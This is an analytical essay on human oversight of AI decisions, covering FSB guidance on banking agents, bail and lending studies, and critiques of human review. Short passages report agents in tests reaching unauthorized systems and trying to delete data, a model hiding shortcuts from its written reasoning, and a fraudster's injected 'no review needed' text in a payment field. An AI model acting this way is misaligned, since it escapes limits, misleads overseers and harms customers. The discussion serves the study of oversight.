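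To catch rubber-stamping, firms would look for reviewers who consistently approve what agents recommend. They would also investigate reviewers who override agents so often that the agents appear to be pursuing the wrong goal. But if agents make errors in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%, and would have about a 5% chance of approving 300 cases in a row. A reviewer who catches only half the errors would have about a 22% chance. At 96 cases a day, a supervisor's perfect agreement would have to last more than three days before it looked suspicious, and longer before it was strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Firms could get an answer sooner by adding cases with known errors to the queue, if those errors resemble real ones.

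The Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, although firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's oversight recommendations as shaped by the limits of human review at scale.

A hypothetical example shows the appeal of reviewing only risky actions. Of 50,000 actions, 500 are wrong. A second AI system flags 80% of the wrong actions and 1% of the correct ones, leaving 895 cases that nine or ten people can review in a day. If they catch half the errors they see, they stop 200 wrong actions. At the same catch rate, the 520 people needed to review every action would stop 250. The smaller team therefore stops four-fifths as many wrong actions with about 2% of the staff.

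The result depends heavily on the 80%. A monitor built on the same model as the agent, and reading the same file, may make the same mistakes. If the file has no record of the roofer's truck, both systems will register an unexplained $9,400 from a hacked account. Using a different model for the monitor would help with reasoning errors, but the monitor would still have to look beyond the file, or ask the customer, to find out about the truck.

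Firms also need a way to take control back. The FSB suggests deciding in advance what level of performance should trigger a change in oversight. For example, a bank might return to approving every freeze if sampled errors pass 0.5%. The FSB also recommends a kill switch, which could shut an agent down completely or hand its work back to people in stages. Both options require people who can do the work, so a bank that had dismissed most of its fraud analysts would have to choose between running a faulty agent and letting alerts pile up. It may not be able to switch to another company's model quickly, since some participants at the Bank of England roundtables expected changing suppliers to get harder as agents spread through a firm's core processes.

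### What the final version changed

The FSB's final guidance, published on October 15, 2026, calls for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher and for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask for approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the changes to responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents pose.

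The FSB also dropped a proposal from June that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance instead asks firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees had some use, because the individual logins, spending limits and dual authorization that banks developed to control staff can also be applied to agents. But it is misleading about motives and scale. A bank can usually expect an employee to know that deleting a customer's records is a bad way to close a complaint, and to fear dismissal for doing it. A fault in an agent also has wider effects than one clerk's carelessness, because it affects every copy the bank runs.

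*全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that draws on an analysis by the law firm Skadden, reports that the final guidance also introduces "least agency", meaning that a firm should give an agent only the permissions and access its assigned task requires. The draft had already recommended much the same for access, calling it "least privilege". Identifiers must now also let a firm tell agents apart from human users, which helps investigators establish whether a person approved a payment.

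The same article describes a large international bank whose agentic system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day and drives 75% of the bank's rules for preventing card fraud. No workforce could inspect that many signals, which supports the argument about volume. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence that the system makes good decisions. Losses can fall for other reasons, and a system can also reduce them by blocking more honest customers, which the figure doesn't measure.

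DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that all 12 of the FSB's practices are voluntary. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had objected to this in its response to the draft. It warned that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose the practices that matched their existing habits. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it was "strongly aligned" with the approach, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, praised the effort to promote consistency across countries. Banks have their own reasons to want agents that don't lose money, so industry support doesn't make the controls weak. But those reasons are much stronger for payments than for freezes, where most of the harm from a mistake falls on the customer.

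### Guidance in Britain and the United States

Most participants at the Bank of England roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They preferred the Bank's existing approach, which sets out principles and the outcomes firms should achieve, but some wanted regulators to share examples of good and bad practice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has since published such examples in *AI in financial services* (2026), based on its supervision and on programs in which firms test AI with its support.

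The FCA also commissioned the Mills Review of how AI could change retail finance in the longer term. The review appeared in July 2026, after members of Parliament had criticized regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). It also covers agents that customers use to manage their own money. A bank's internal controls can make its own agent stop and ask before sending $5,000, but when a customer's agent sends the instruction, the bank may not know whether the customer has seen it.

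FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that people may struggle to trace decisions that involve many steps. It suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to restrict what agents do and how to track their actions. These suggestions closely resemble the FSB's, and both leave firms to decide what triggers human review.

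American banks have had less guidance. In 2026, US banking regulators issued model-risk guidance on how banks should test and manage the models they rely on, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that acts on the score.

A separate document from the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, partly fills the gap. It gives bank examiners a framework for assessing what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, and includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into tiers by risk. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, which also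 fits with sorting by risk. Deciding which uses are low-risk is difficult, since even an agent that only summarizes fraud alerts can mislead the analyst who decides on the freeze.

### Agents that overstep their limits

Controls on agents work only if the agents stay within them, and in tests in 2026 some agents got past their limits and entered systems without permission. The FSB's final guidance cites a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems. DIGIT reports that one agent tried to delete data files.

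Supporters can reply that a bank should never depend on an agent's cooperation. If the bank writes a $1,000 limit into the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, forget it during a long task or follow a fraudster's message instead. The bank can also program the payment system to reject any payment above $1,000 that lacks an employee's approval. That limit holds even if the agent ignores its instructions, as long as the agent can't alter the payment system or forge the approval. The insurer also found the problem in testing, before it could affect customers, which is what supporters want testing to do.

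This reply is convincing for an agent with a few narrow tools, but less so for one that can write and run its own software. Such an agent has many more ways around a barrier, and the bank may have configured one badly. The FSB's draft recommends several layers of security so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It also recommends limiting agents' contact with outside systems and other agents until the firm is confident that its agents can handle that contact safely.

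An agent can also do great harm through actions that each stay within its limits. If it has permission to freeze accounts, it could freeze 10,000 in an hour. An hourly cap on freezes would stop this much faster than a person watching a dashboard could. Trading firms need similar caps because automated trading can build up losses very quickly. The bank would have to set its cap carefully, since a real wave of fraud may also require thousands of freezes.

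### Logs that leave things out

Supervising a system also depends on knowing what it did, and an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, which would look like success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

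A bank could cause the same problem with good intentions. If its compliance staff saw in an agent's logs that it sometimes skips an identity check, they might have the supplier train the model on those logs to remove passages that mention skipping it. The training might stop the agent from skipping the check, or only from mentioning that it does.

Supervisors can best answer this objection by relying on records that the agent doesn't write. The customer database can log every file the agent opens, and the payment system can log every transfer. If the agent never queried the identity service, the service's log will contain no query, even if the agent reported making one. In its draft, the FSB asks for records of the tools and data an agent used as well as its reasoning, so a firm that follows the draft can compare the two. Reviewers who sample decisions don't have to depend on the agent's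 explanation either, because they can judge each decision against the facts of the case.

Records of actions are less useful to the person affected. They could show that the agent opened three files and froze the roofer's account at 2:14 a.m., but not which fact led to the freeze, so he wouldn't know what to dispute. The bank could learn more by rerunning the case with the bill of sale for the truck added. A general-purpose model may respond differently each time, so the bank would have to run both versions many times. If the agent froze the account in 96 of 100 runs without the bill of sale and in 4 of 100 with it, the roofer would know to send it.

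## The case for automated decisions with a right of appeal

The roofer could send his bill of sale only after the bank had locked his account. People who favor automation with a right of appeal accept that, for many decisions, the person affected can respond only afterward, provided that the machine has a tested record and someone can quickly undo its mistakes. They compare the machine with the people it would replace, who may be tired, rushed or prejudiced, and whose errors often go uncounted.

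### An accurate decision or a human one

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four reasons for giving people such a right against the government and rejects them all. The first is accuracy, but Huq reads the evidence as showing that models usually make fewer mistakes overall than people on tasks that both could do.

The second reason is that people want to take part in decisions about them and give their side. Huq replies that a hearing can be humiliating, since a powerful stranger airs the applicant's failings and may simply dislike the applicant. The third reason is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. But officials often act without giving reasons, and people supply reasons for a model's decisions earlier, when they choose its goal and data. The last reason is that machines may concentrate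 power in governments and large companies. Huq shares this worry but doubts that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by each asking for a human to decide.

Huq uses federal sentencing as an example of human discretion doing harm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which in effect let judges override a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

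Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 10% risk, about 10% go on to do what it predicted. Huq's use of the term also includes sound training data and respect for due process, privacy and equality.

Huq would not automate moral judgments, or decisions where there is too little past data or no measurable outcome to predict, which limits the proposal's use in policing. Bail fits fairly well because it depends on what a defendant will do next. The argument gives little support to automating an arrest for last week's burglary, which depends on what already happened and whether the evidence is good enough. Predicting loan defaults is a good fit, although Huq is writing about governments, not lenders.

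The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* backs Huq and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, but wants other legal mechanisms to strengthen people's agency. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human flaws don't justify handing decisions to machines, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

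### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence for automated decisions comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past New York City cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did, but selecting them with the model, could have cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, using the model could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. A court could get either gain in full or some of each. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in these headline figures, since that is the risk New York law told judges to consider.

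The researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

Judges have some information that a model lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. But judges in a courtroom can also be distracted by fatigue or a defendant's manner, so extra information can make a prediction better or worse.

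### The outcomes nobody sees

The New York result is a simulation because of the selective-labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases him, and a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. A loan officer approves 70, of whom 7 default. A model would also approve 70, including 60 the officer approved and 10 the officer refused.

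| Group | People | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both | 60 | 3 |
| Approved by the officer only | 10 | 4 |
| Approved by the model only | 10 | Unknown, from 0 to 10 |
| Refused by both | 20 | Unknown, but irrelevant to the comparison |

The officer's total is 7 defaults, and the model's is between 3 and 13. If the ten unknown applicants would repay as reliably as the 60, the model roughly halves the defaults. But the officer may have turned the ten down because they mentioned that their employer was closing, which the application form doesn't record. If more than four of the ten would default, the model does worse than the officer.

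D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could tell from its records whether the AI was right to be stricter than a loan officer, but not whether the AI was right to be more generous. The missing evidence is about the applicants whom loan officers refused. When a refusal is wrong, the applicant bears a loss that the lender never sees, whereas a bad loan costs the lender money and shows up in its accounts.

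Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and Kleinberg and colleagues used this to reduce the problem. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80% of a similar group, researchers can start with the lenient judge's releases and have the model pick people to jail until it reaches 80%. The outcome for everyone still free is on record, so the researchers can compare the model with the stricter judge. But this method can't test how the model would do if it released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed, and the claim about cutting jail numbers depends on such people.

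### A randomized test on car loans

A large American car lender ran a more direct test. In 2013 it launched an automated underwriting system that, unlike the New York model, made real decisions with no person involved. The lender also kept its human underwriters, and each application had an equal chance of going to them or to the system. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analyzed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, which led to about 140,000 loans.

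The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got much worse on risky and complex loans, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts the common advice to automate easy cases and leave hard ones to people.

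Part of the gap came from the human underwriters' incentives. The lender competed with others for each loan, and it imposed tougher terms when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business favored risky borrowers just below that threshold and charged them less. Among loans just below the threshold, those underwritten by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those underwritten by people.

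The borrowers didn't clearly benefit. Interest rates on the machine's loans were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, or about 0.29 points higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between the borrowers, cars and loans. On a $20,000 loan, the larger figure adds roughly $80 in interest in the first year. The lender measured success by profit, so some of the human "errors" may have been cheap loans to people who needed them. Random assignment also doesn't show whether the applicants refused by the machine or by humans would have repaid.

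Khoei, an economist at the University of Kentucky, cites other lending studies in which automation processed applications faster without raising default risk, reduced discrimination, and extended credit to riskier borrowers without increasing defaults.

### A general-purpose model sets bail

A newer study of bail is less favorable to machines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the recommendation of a simple risk score based on age and criminal history. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the score had decided alone.

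Following the score would have led to more needless cash bail, meaning bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The score was not clearly better at identifying people who would miss court or offend. Because of selective labels, the researchers could calculate only a range for each difference, but the ranges were narrow enough to show that the score was harsher. For missed court dates, the data showed that the judge's decisions were better if a needless bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly lenient release. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. Below those values, the data didn't show which was better, and they didn't show the score to be better at any weight the researchers tried.

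They also gave the same coded facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge. It set needless bail more often and was not clearly better at identifying risky defendants.

These results don't flatly contradict New York's. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge decided without seeing the score, the judge set cash bail 25% of the time, and following the score would have meant setting it 36% of the time. A stricter cutoff produces more needless bail even if the score ranks defendants well, and a court could loosen it. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this difference by holding the jailing rate equal. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it had twelve facts, one prompt and no hearing to go on. Its failure is a good reason to test a general-purpose model before a court relies on it, but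 is little evidence of how well a current one would do.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of machines with people in criminal justice research "yield mixed results". They cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at telling risky defendants from safe ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Very few such studies report calibration, so a defendant who claimed Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would often find that nobody had measured the tool's calibration.

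### Why these results don't vouch for agents

The car lender's system predicted one outcome from a fixed set of facts, and the lender could later check the result. An agent that investigates suspicious payments has a much looser task, because it chooses which records to open and may choose differently the next time. If it takes eight steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all eight right only about 85% of the time, assuming independent errors.

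The outcome is also harder to check. A lender finds out whether a car loan defaults, but a bank may never learn whether a payment it reported as money laundering was innocent. Without reliable data on outcomes, nobody can calculate the error rate that the argument for automation depends on.

General-purpose models also read text that strangers write. A fraudster might mislead an agent by typing "verified by compliance, no review needed" into a payment's reference field. This wouldn't change a conventional credit score, which has no input for that text.

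Agents have one advantage over scoring models, which is that they can read letters as well as forms. They might therefore have approved the right people among the ten unknown applicants. A bank could test this by copying the car lender's design. It would assign cases at random to the agent or to analysts, then have investigators look for mistakes without knowing whether the agent or an analyst made each decision. A good result would apply only to the agent and task tested.

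### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain has largely adopted this position in law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Firms no longer need one of that article's three exceptions to automate most serious decisions, and can rely on ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests.

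Most of the protection comes after the decision is made. A firm must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. These safeguards don't require an answer within hours.

Firms must still meet some conditions before they automate a decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the firm needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The Act also created a short list of "recognised" interests, including crime prevention, that firms can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. A firm that relies on one of these can't fully automate a serious decision. A British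 bank that wanted its agent to freeze accounts on its own would therefore have to weigh its customers' interests first.

Under separate rules, police may now also make fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone, with similar safeguards afterward. If a decision uses sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person, police need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorizes the decision. They can also withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, but a suspect who doesn't know about the decision can't offer an innocent explanation. The Act doesn't let software order arrests. In England and Wales, an officer still needs reasonable grounds to arrest someone without a warrant.

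### Who appeals

The right to appeal needs its own defense, because Huq's argument counts against it. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One person eventually checked the result and found the error. Huq doubts that giving everyone such a review would reduce mistakes overall. Money, education and social class would influence who appealed, some people with bad claims would win, and reviewers would struggle to tell those claims from valid ones like Taylor's. Huq would rather spend the money for reviews on auditing and improving the system.

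In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both system-wide regulation and an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process. The roofer's case supports them. An audit might show that the agent freezes too many tradespeople's accounts, but only the roofer knows about the truck. A bank employee could also check his evidence of the sale in minutes. Appeals should work best when the person has a document that can be checked this easily, and worst when the reviewer must decide whether to believe a story.

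Most people don't appeal, however. American health insurance gives a rough idea of the scale. According to KFF, a health policy research group, private Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. For every 1,000 denials, there were about 117 appeals and 96 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 883 denials that weren't appealed were presumably sounder. But if even a tenth of them were wrong, 88 mistakes went uncorrected, almost as many as were corrected on appeal.

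Low appeal rates can also make a bad system look good. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly freezes 200 of 1,000 accounts, and 30 of those customers appeal and win. If the bank counts only successful appeals, it will record an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 20%. This is the selective-labels problem again, since the bank learns the truth only about customers who appealed. Supporters of appeals therefore need random audits too, and should not assume that customers who don't appeal agree with the decision.

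### What an appeal can repair

A refused car loan is fairly easy to put right. When the lender reconsiders, the applicant has lost a few days and perhaps a particular car. A frozen account does more harm the longer it stays frozen. If the roofer's rent is due on Tuesday, and his appeal succeeds and the bank unlocks his account on Thursday, he may still have an angry landlord and owe a late fee, though compensation could cover the fee.

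The case for deciding first and reviewing later is very weak for arrests, even if the machine is more accurate than the average officer, because an appeal cannot undo time spent in jail. In the United States, someone arrested without a warrant is generally entitled to have a judge review the grounds within 48 hours. That is quick by legal standards, but it can still mean two nights in jail.

A bank could reduce the harm from automated account freezes by letting rent, wages and grocery payments through while it investigates, and by having an employee review each freeze within a few hours, whether or not the customer complains. A lender could let software approve loans and send only the proposed refusals to a person. That would protect applicants, but it would save much less labor if most applications fail. In the car-loan study, about 2 million applications led to only 140,000 loans, although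 some approved applicants probably borrowed elsewhere.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because Britain and the United States both forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him for suspected money laundering. The roofer may learn that his account is locked but not that the bank has reported him. He can then appeal the freeze but not correct the report that later reaches the police.

An appeal also loses much of its value if another machine effectively decides it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it, and the agency would investigate the disagreement if the referee revised it. The stated aim was to cut the time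 for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees would have good reason to sign, because they would have little time to review each ruling and disagreeing would trigger an investigation.

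## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Nevada's plan would satisfy most rules that require a human decision, because a referee signs every ruling. Skeptics of review think such rules can do harm, because institutions accept software they would otherwise reject when they are promised a human check. Before anyone uses a tool, these skeptics want proof that it is fit for the job and that people can catch its mistakes. They don't conclude that machines should decide alone.

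### Two flaws in oversight policies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often override the software in the wrong cases, according to most of the experiments and court data Green cites. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it precisely.

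Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks this is more demanding than their old job, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The argument is strongest when the reviewer and the software have the same information, and weaker when the reviewer can find out something new, for example by asking a roofer why a stranger paid him $9,400.

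The second flaw is that if review doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to deserve that influence. If the court didn't trust COMPAS, it should have barred judges from using it.

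Green applies the same reasoning to overrides, which some regulators treat as a sign of healthy review. On Green's view, if staff must often overrule a tool because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. That standard seems too strict for tools that only screen cases. A bank might deliberately set a fraud detector to flag too many payments and expect analysts to clear most of them, which does little harm if the payments go through in the meantime.

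### The moral crumple zone

Human review can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the system's vendors blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

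The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) discusses Elish's idea and describes a collision involving the US Navy destroyer *John McCain*. The crew lost track of which station was steering, and the display showed this in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the navigation system on its destroyers.

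Fear of blame can also make the review worse. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The vendor insists that doctors make the final decision, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A bank analyst faces similar pressure, because they could be blamed for unlocking an account that turns out to belong to a money launderer. Keeping the account locked is safer for the analyst, even when it is worse for the customer.

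*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against "scapegoating" reviewers for failures outside their control, and asks lawmakers to consider, when they assign responsibility, how effective each type of review can be. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the reviewer toward people outside the loop. In a moral crumple zone, one person takes the blame for a harm that somebody else had control over. This differs from a "responsibility gap", where nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible.

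### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers add a human without saying what the human is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume that combining the two will produce the strengths of both, but it can just as easily produce a slow, biased human working with an inflexible machine. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide.

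They distinguish nine jobs, which can overlap. The examples here are invented.

| Job | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, unusual cases and bias | An analyst learns that the roofer sold a truck |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A supervisor halts an agent that is freezing thousands of accounts |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A loan officer explains a refusal |
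| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | A detective hears a suspect's account in person |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A named officer swears to a warrant application |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A bank names a reviewer to reassure its regulator |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A required signature limits how many face searches police run |
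| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A union contract protects analysts' posts |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A call-center worker enters a customer's complaint |

Each job a human reviewer might do requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, but one who gives reasons for it only has to understand it. A reviewer who is there only to take the blame needs no power. If a bank says its analysts correct errors but gives them 72 seconds a case, their real job is probably to stand in or to take the blame.

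Crootof and colleagues also warn that people may defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. If accuracy is the aim, better software might achieve it with fewer staff. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight focus on the official using the system and neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

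### What police stop knowing

An institution may also understand its own decisions less well once it relies on AI. The law professor Jeffrey Vagle (2026) makes this argument about police in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Agnotology is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. The paper opens with Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail after a facial recognition match. Vagle argues that police can't see how the software reached its answer, because its design and data are opaque. They may also stop looking for outside facts that would show whether the answer is right, because the software presents a single "best" answer as if there were nothing more to find.

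Vagle uses the term "cognitive surrender" for giving up one's own judgment in favor of a machine's. General-purpose models encourage this because people take fluent language as a sign of understanding, and because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A detective who asks a model whether the evidence points to a favorite suspect may get the same theory back, worded more confidently. If the arrest proves wrong, the department can blame software that nobody there can explain. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink". In Detroit the officers were blamed, while here nobody is held responsible, but in both cases the leaders who chose the tool can escape blame.

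The missing outside facts seem to matter more than the hidden workings of the software. Checking whether a suspect was in another state on the day of the crime doesn't require understanding a neural network. Software can also log every search and draft, which may be a better record than a detective's memory. Vagle accepts that automation may improve accountability in some uses, but expects the problems to outweigh most of the benefit. Vagle argues from individual cases and psychology, and doesn't measure whether departments that use AI investigate less. Some of the essay's examples of AI errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, are dated. More accurate software wouldn't remove the concern, though, because officers have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

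### Bans, tests and prior approval

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check from each decision to the choice of tool. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the software became.

For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool has passed tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. Green would let software make most decisions that need little judgment if the tool is trustworthy. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments showed that the tool improved their decisions.

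The agency would have to test the reviewers too, first with ordinary volunteers in a lab and then with the officials who would do the work. Green found no policy that required such a test before use. The agency would then publish its case and seek democratic approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, which must first be discussed at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations.

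Crootof and colleagues cite the US rules for automatic train control as a model. The rules require designers to allow for an operator's limited memory and attention, and to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Railroad companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can check them later.

### Testing a face search

Suppose a city's police want to use facial recognition to identify burglars from camera footage. Green's proposal bans this use, so the request would fail immediately. Crootof and colleagues describe how a regulator could rely on human review instead. It would decide that the reviewers' job is to prevent false arrests, set a minimum accuracy for the software, train the reviewers and protect their independence, and audit the results.

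Police could test detectives on 600 matches from closed cases, half right and half wrong. Suppose the detectives reject 270 of the 300 wrong matches and keep 285 of the 300 right ones. In real use, the share of innocent people among those they identify would still depend on how many of the software's matches are wrong. At the Detroit chief's figure of 96%, 960 of every 1,000 matches would be wrong. The detectives would pass on 96 of those along with 38 of the 40 right ones, so about 72% of the people they identified would be innocent. To get that share below 10%, they would have to reject more than 99.5% of the wrong matches.

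A city council that saw only the test score might approve the system, but with both figures it could reject the system or bar police from seeking a warrant without evidence unrelated to the suspect's face. The council should also ask for separate results by race and sex.

### Testing a lending agent

Green wrote about governments but notes that much of the analysis also applies to private organizations. The public doesn't vote on a lender's software, so a financial regulator or an independent auditor would have to take the council's place.

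Suppose an agent reads loan applications, bank statements and letters, and proposes refusals that loan officers can reverse. The lender can test the officers by lending to 200 applicants whose refusals they reversed and to 200 drawn at random from those whose refusals they upheld. If 160 of the first group repay and only 120 of the second, the officers are finding good borrowers whom the agent missed. If about 120 repay in each group, the officers are choosing no better than chance, and the lender can't honestly present their review as a safeguard against wrongful refusals.

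This trial would leave the lender with some bad loans, and the results could take years. A regulator could limit the number of applicants the agent handles until the results are in. It could also ban some practices, such as guessing an applicant's religion from card payments, since neither accuracy nor review would make them acceptable.

### A flawed check or none

Defenders of review can reply that even a poor check may prevent a lot of harm. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and start taking their wages and tax refunds with no person involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different from the others, so review may not explain the whole gap. Green also acknowledges a study in which child-welfare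 staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Requiring proof before use can also become a formality, just as a reviewer's signature can. Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it let many developers of high-risk systems certify themselves. A vendor can choose easy test cases, and detectives who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift. Council members may approve a report they don't understand, and the police chief can later point to their vote to deflect blame. Green concedes that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

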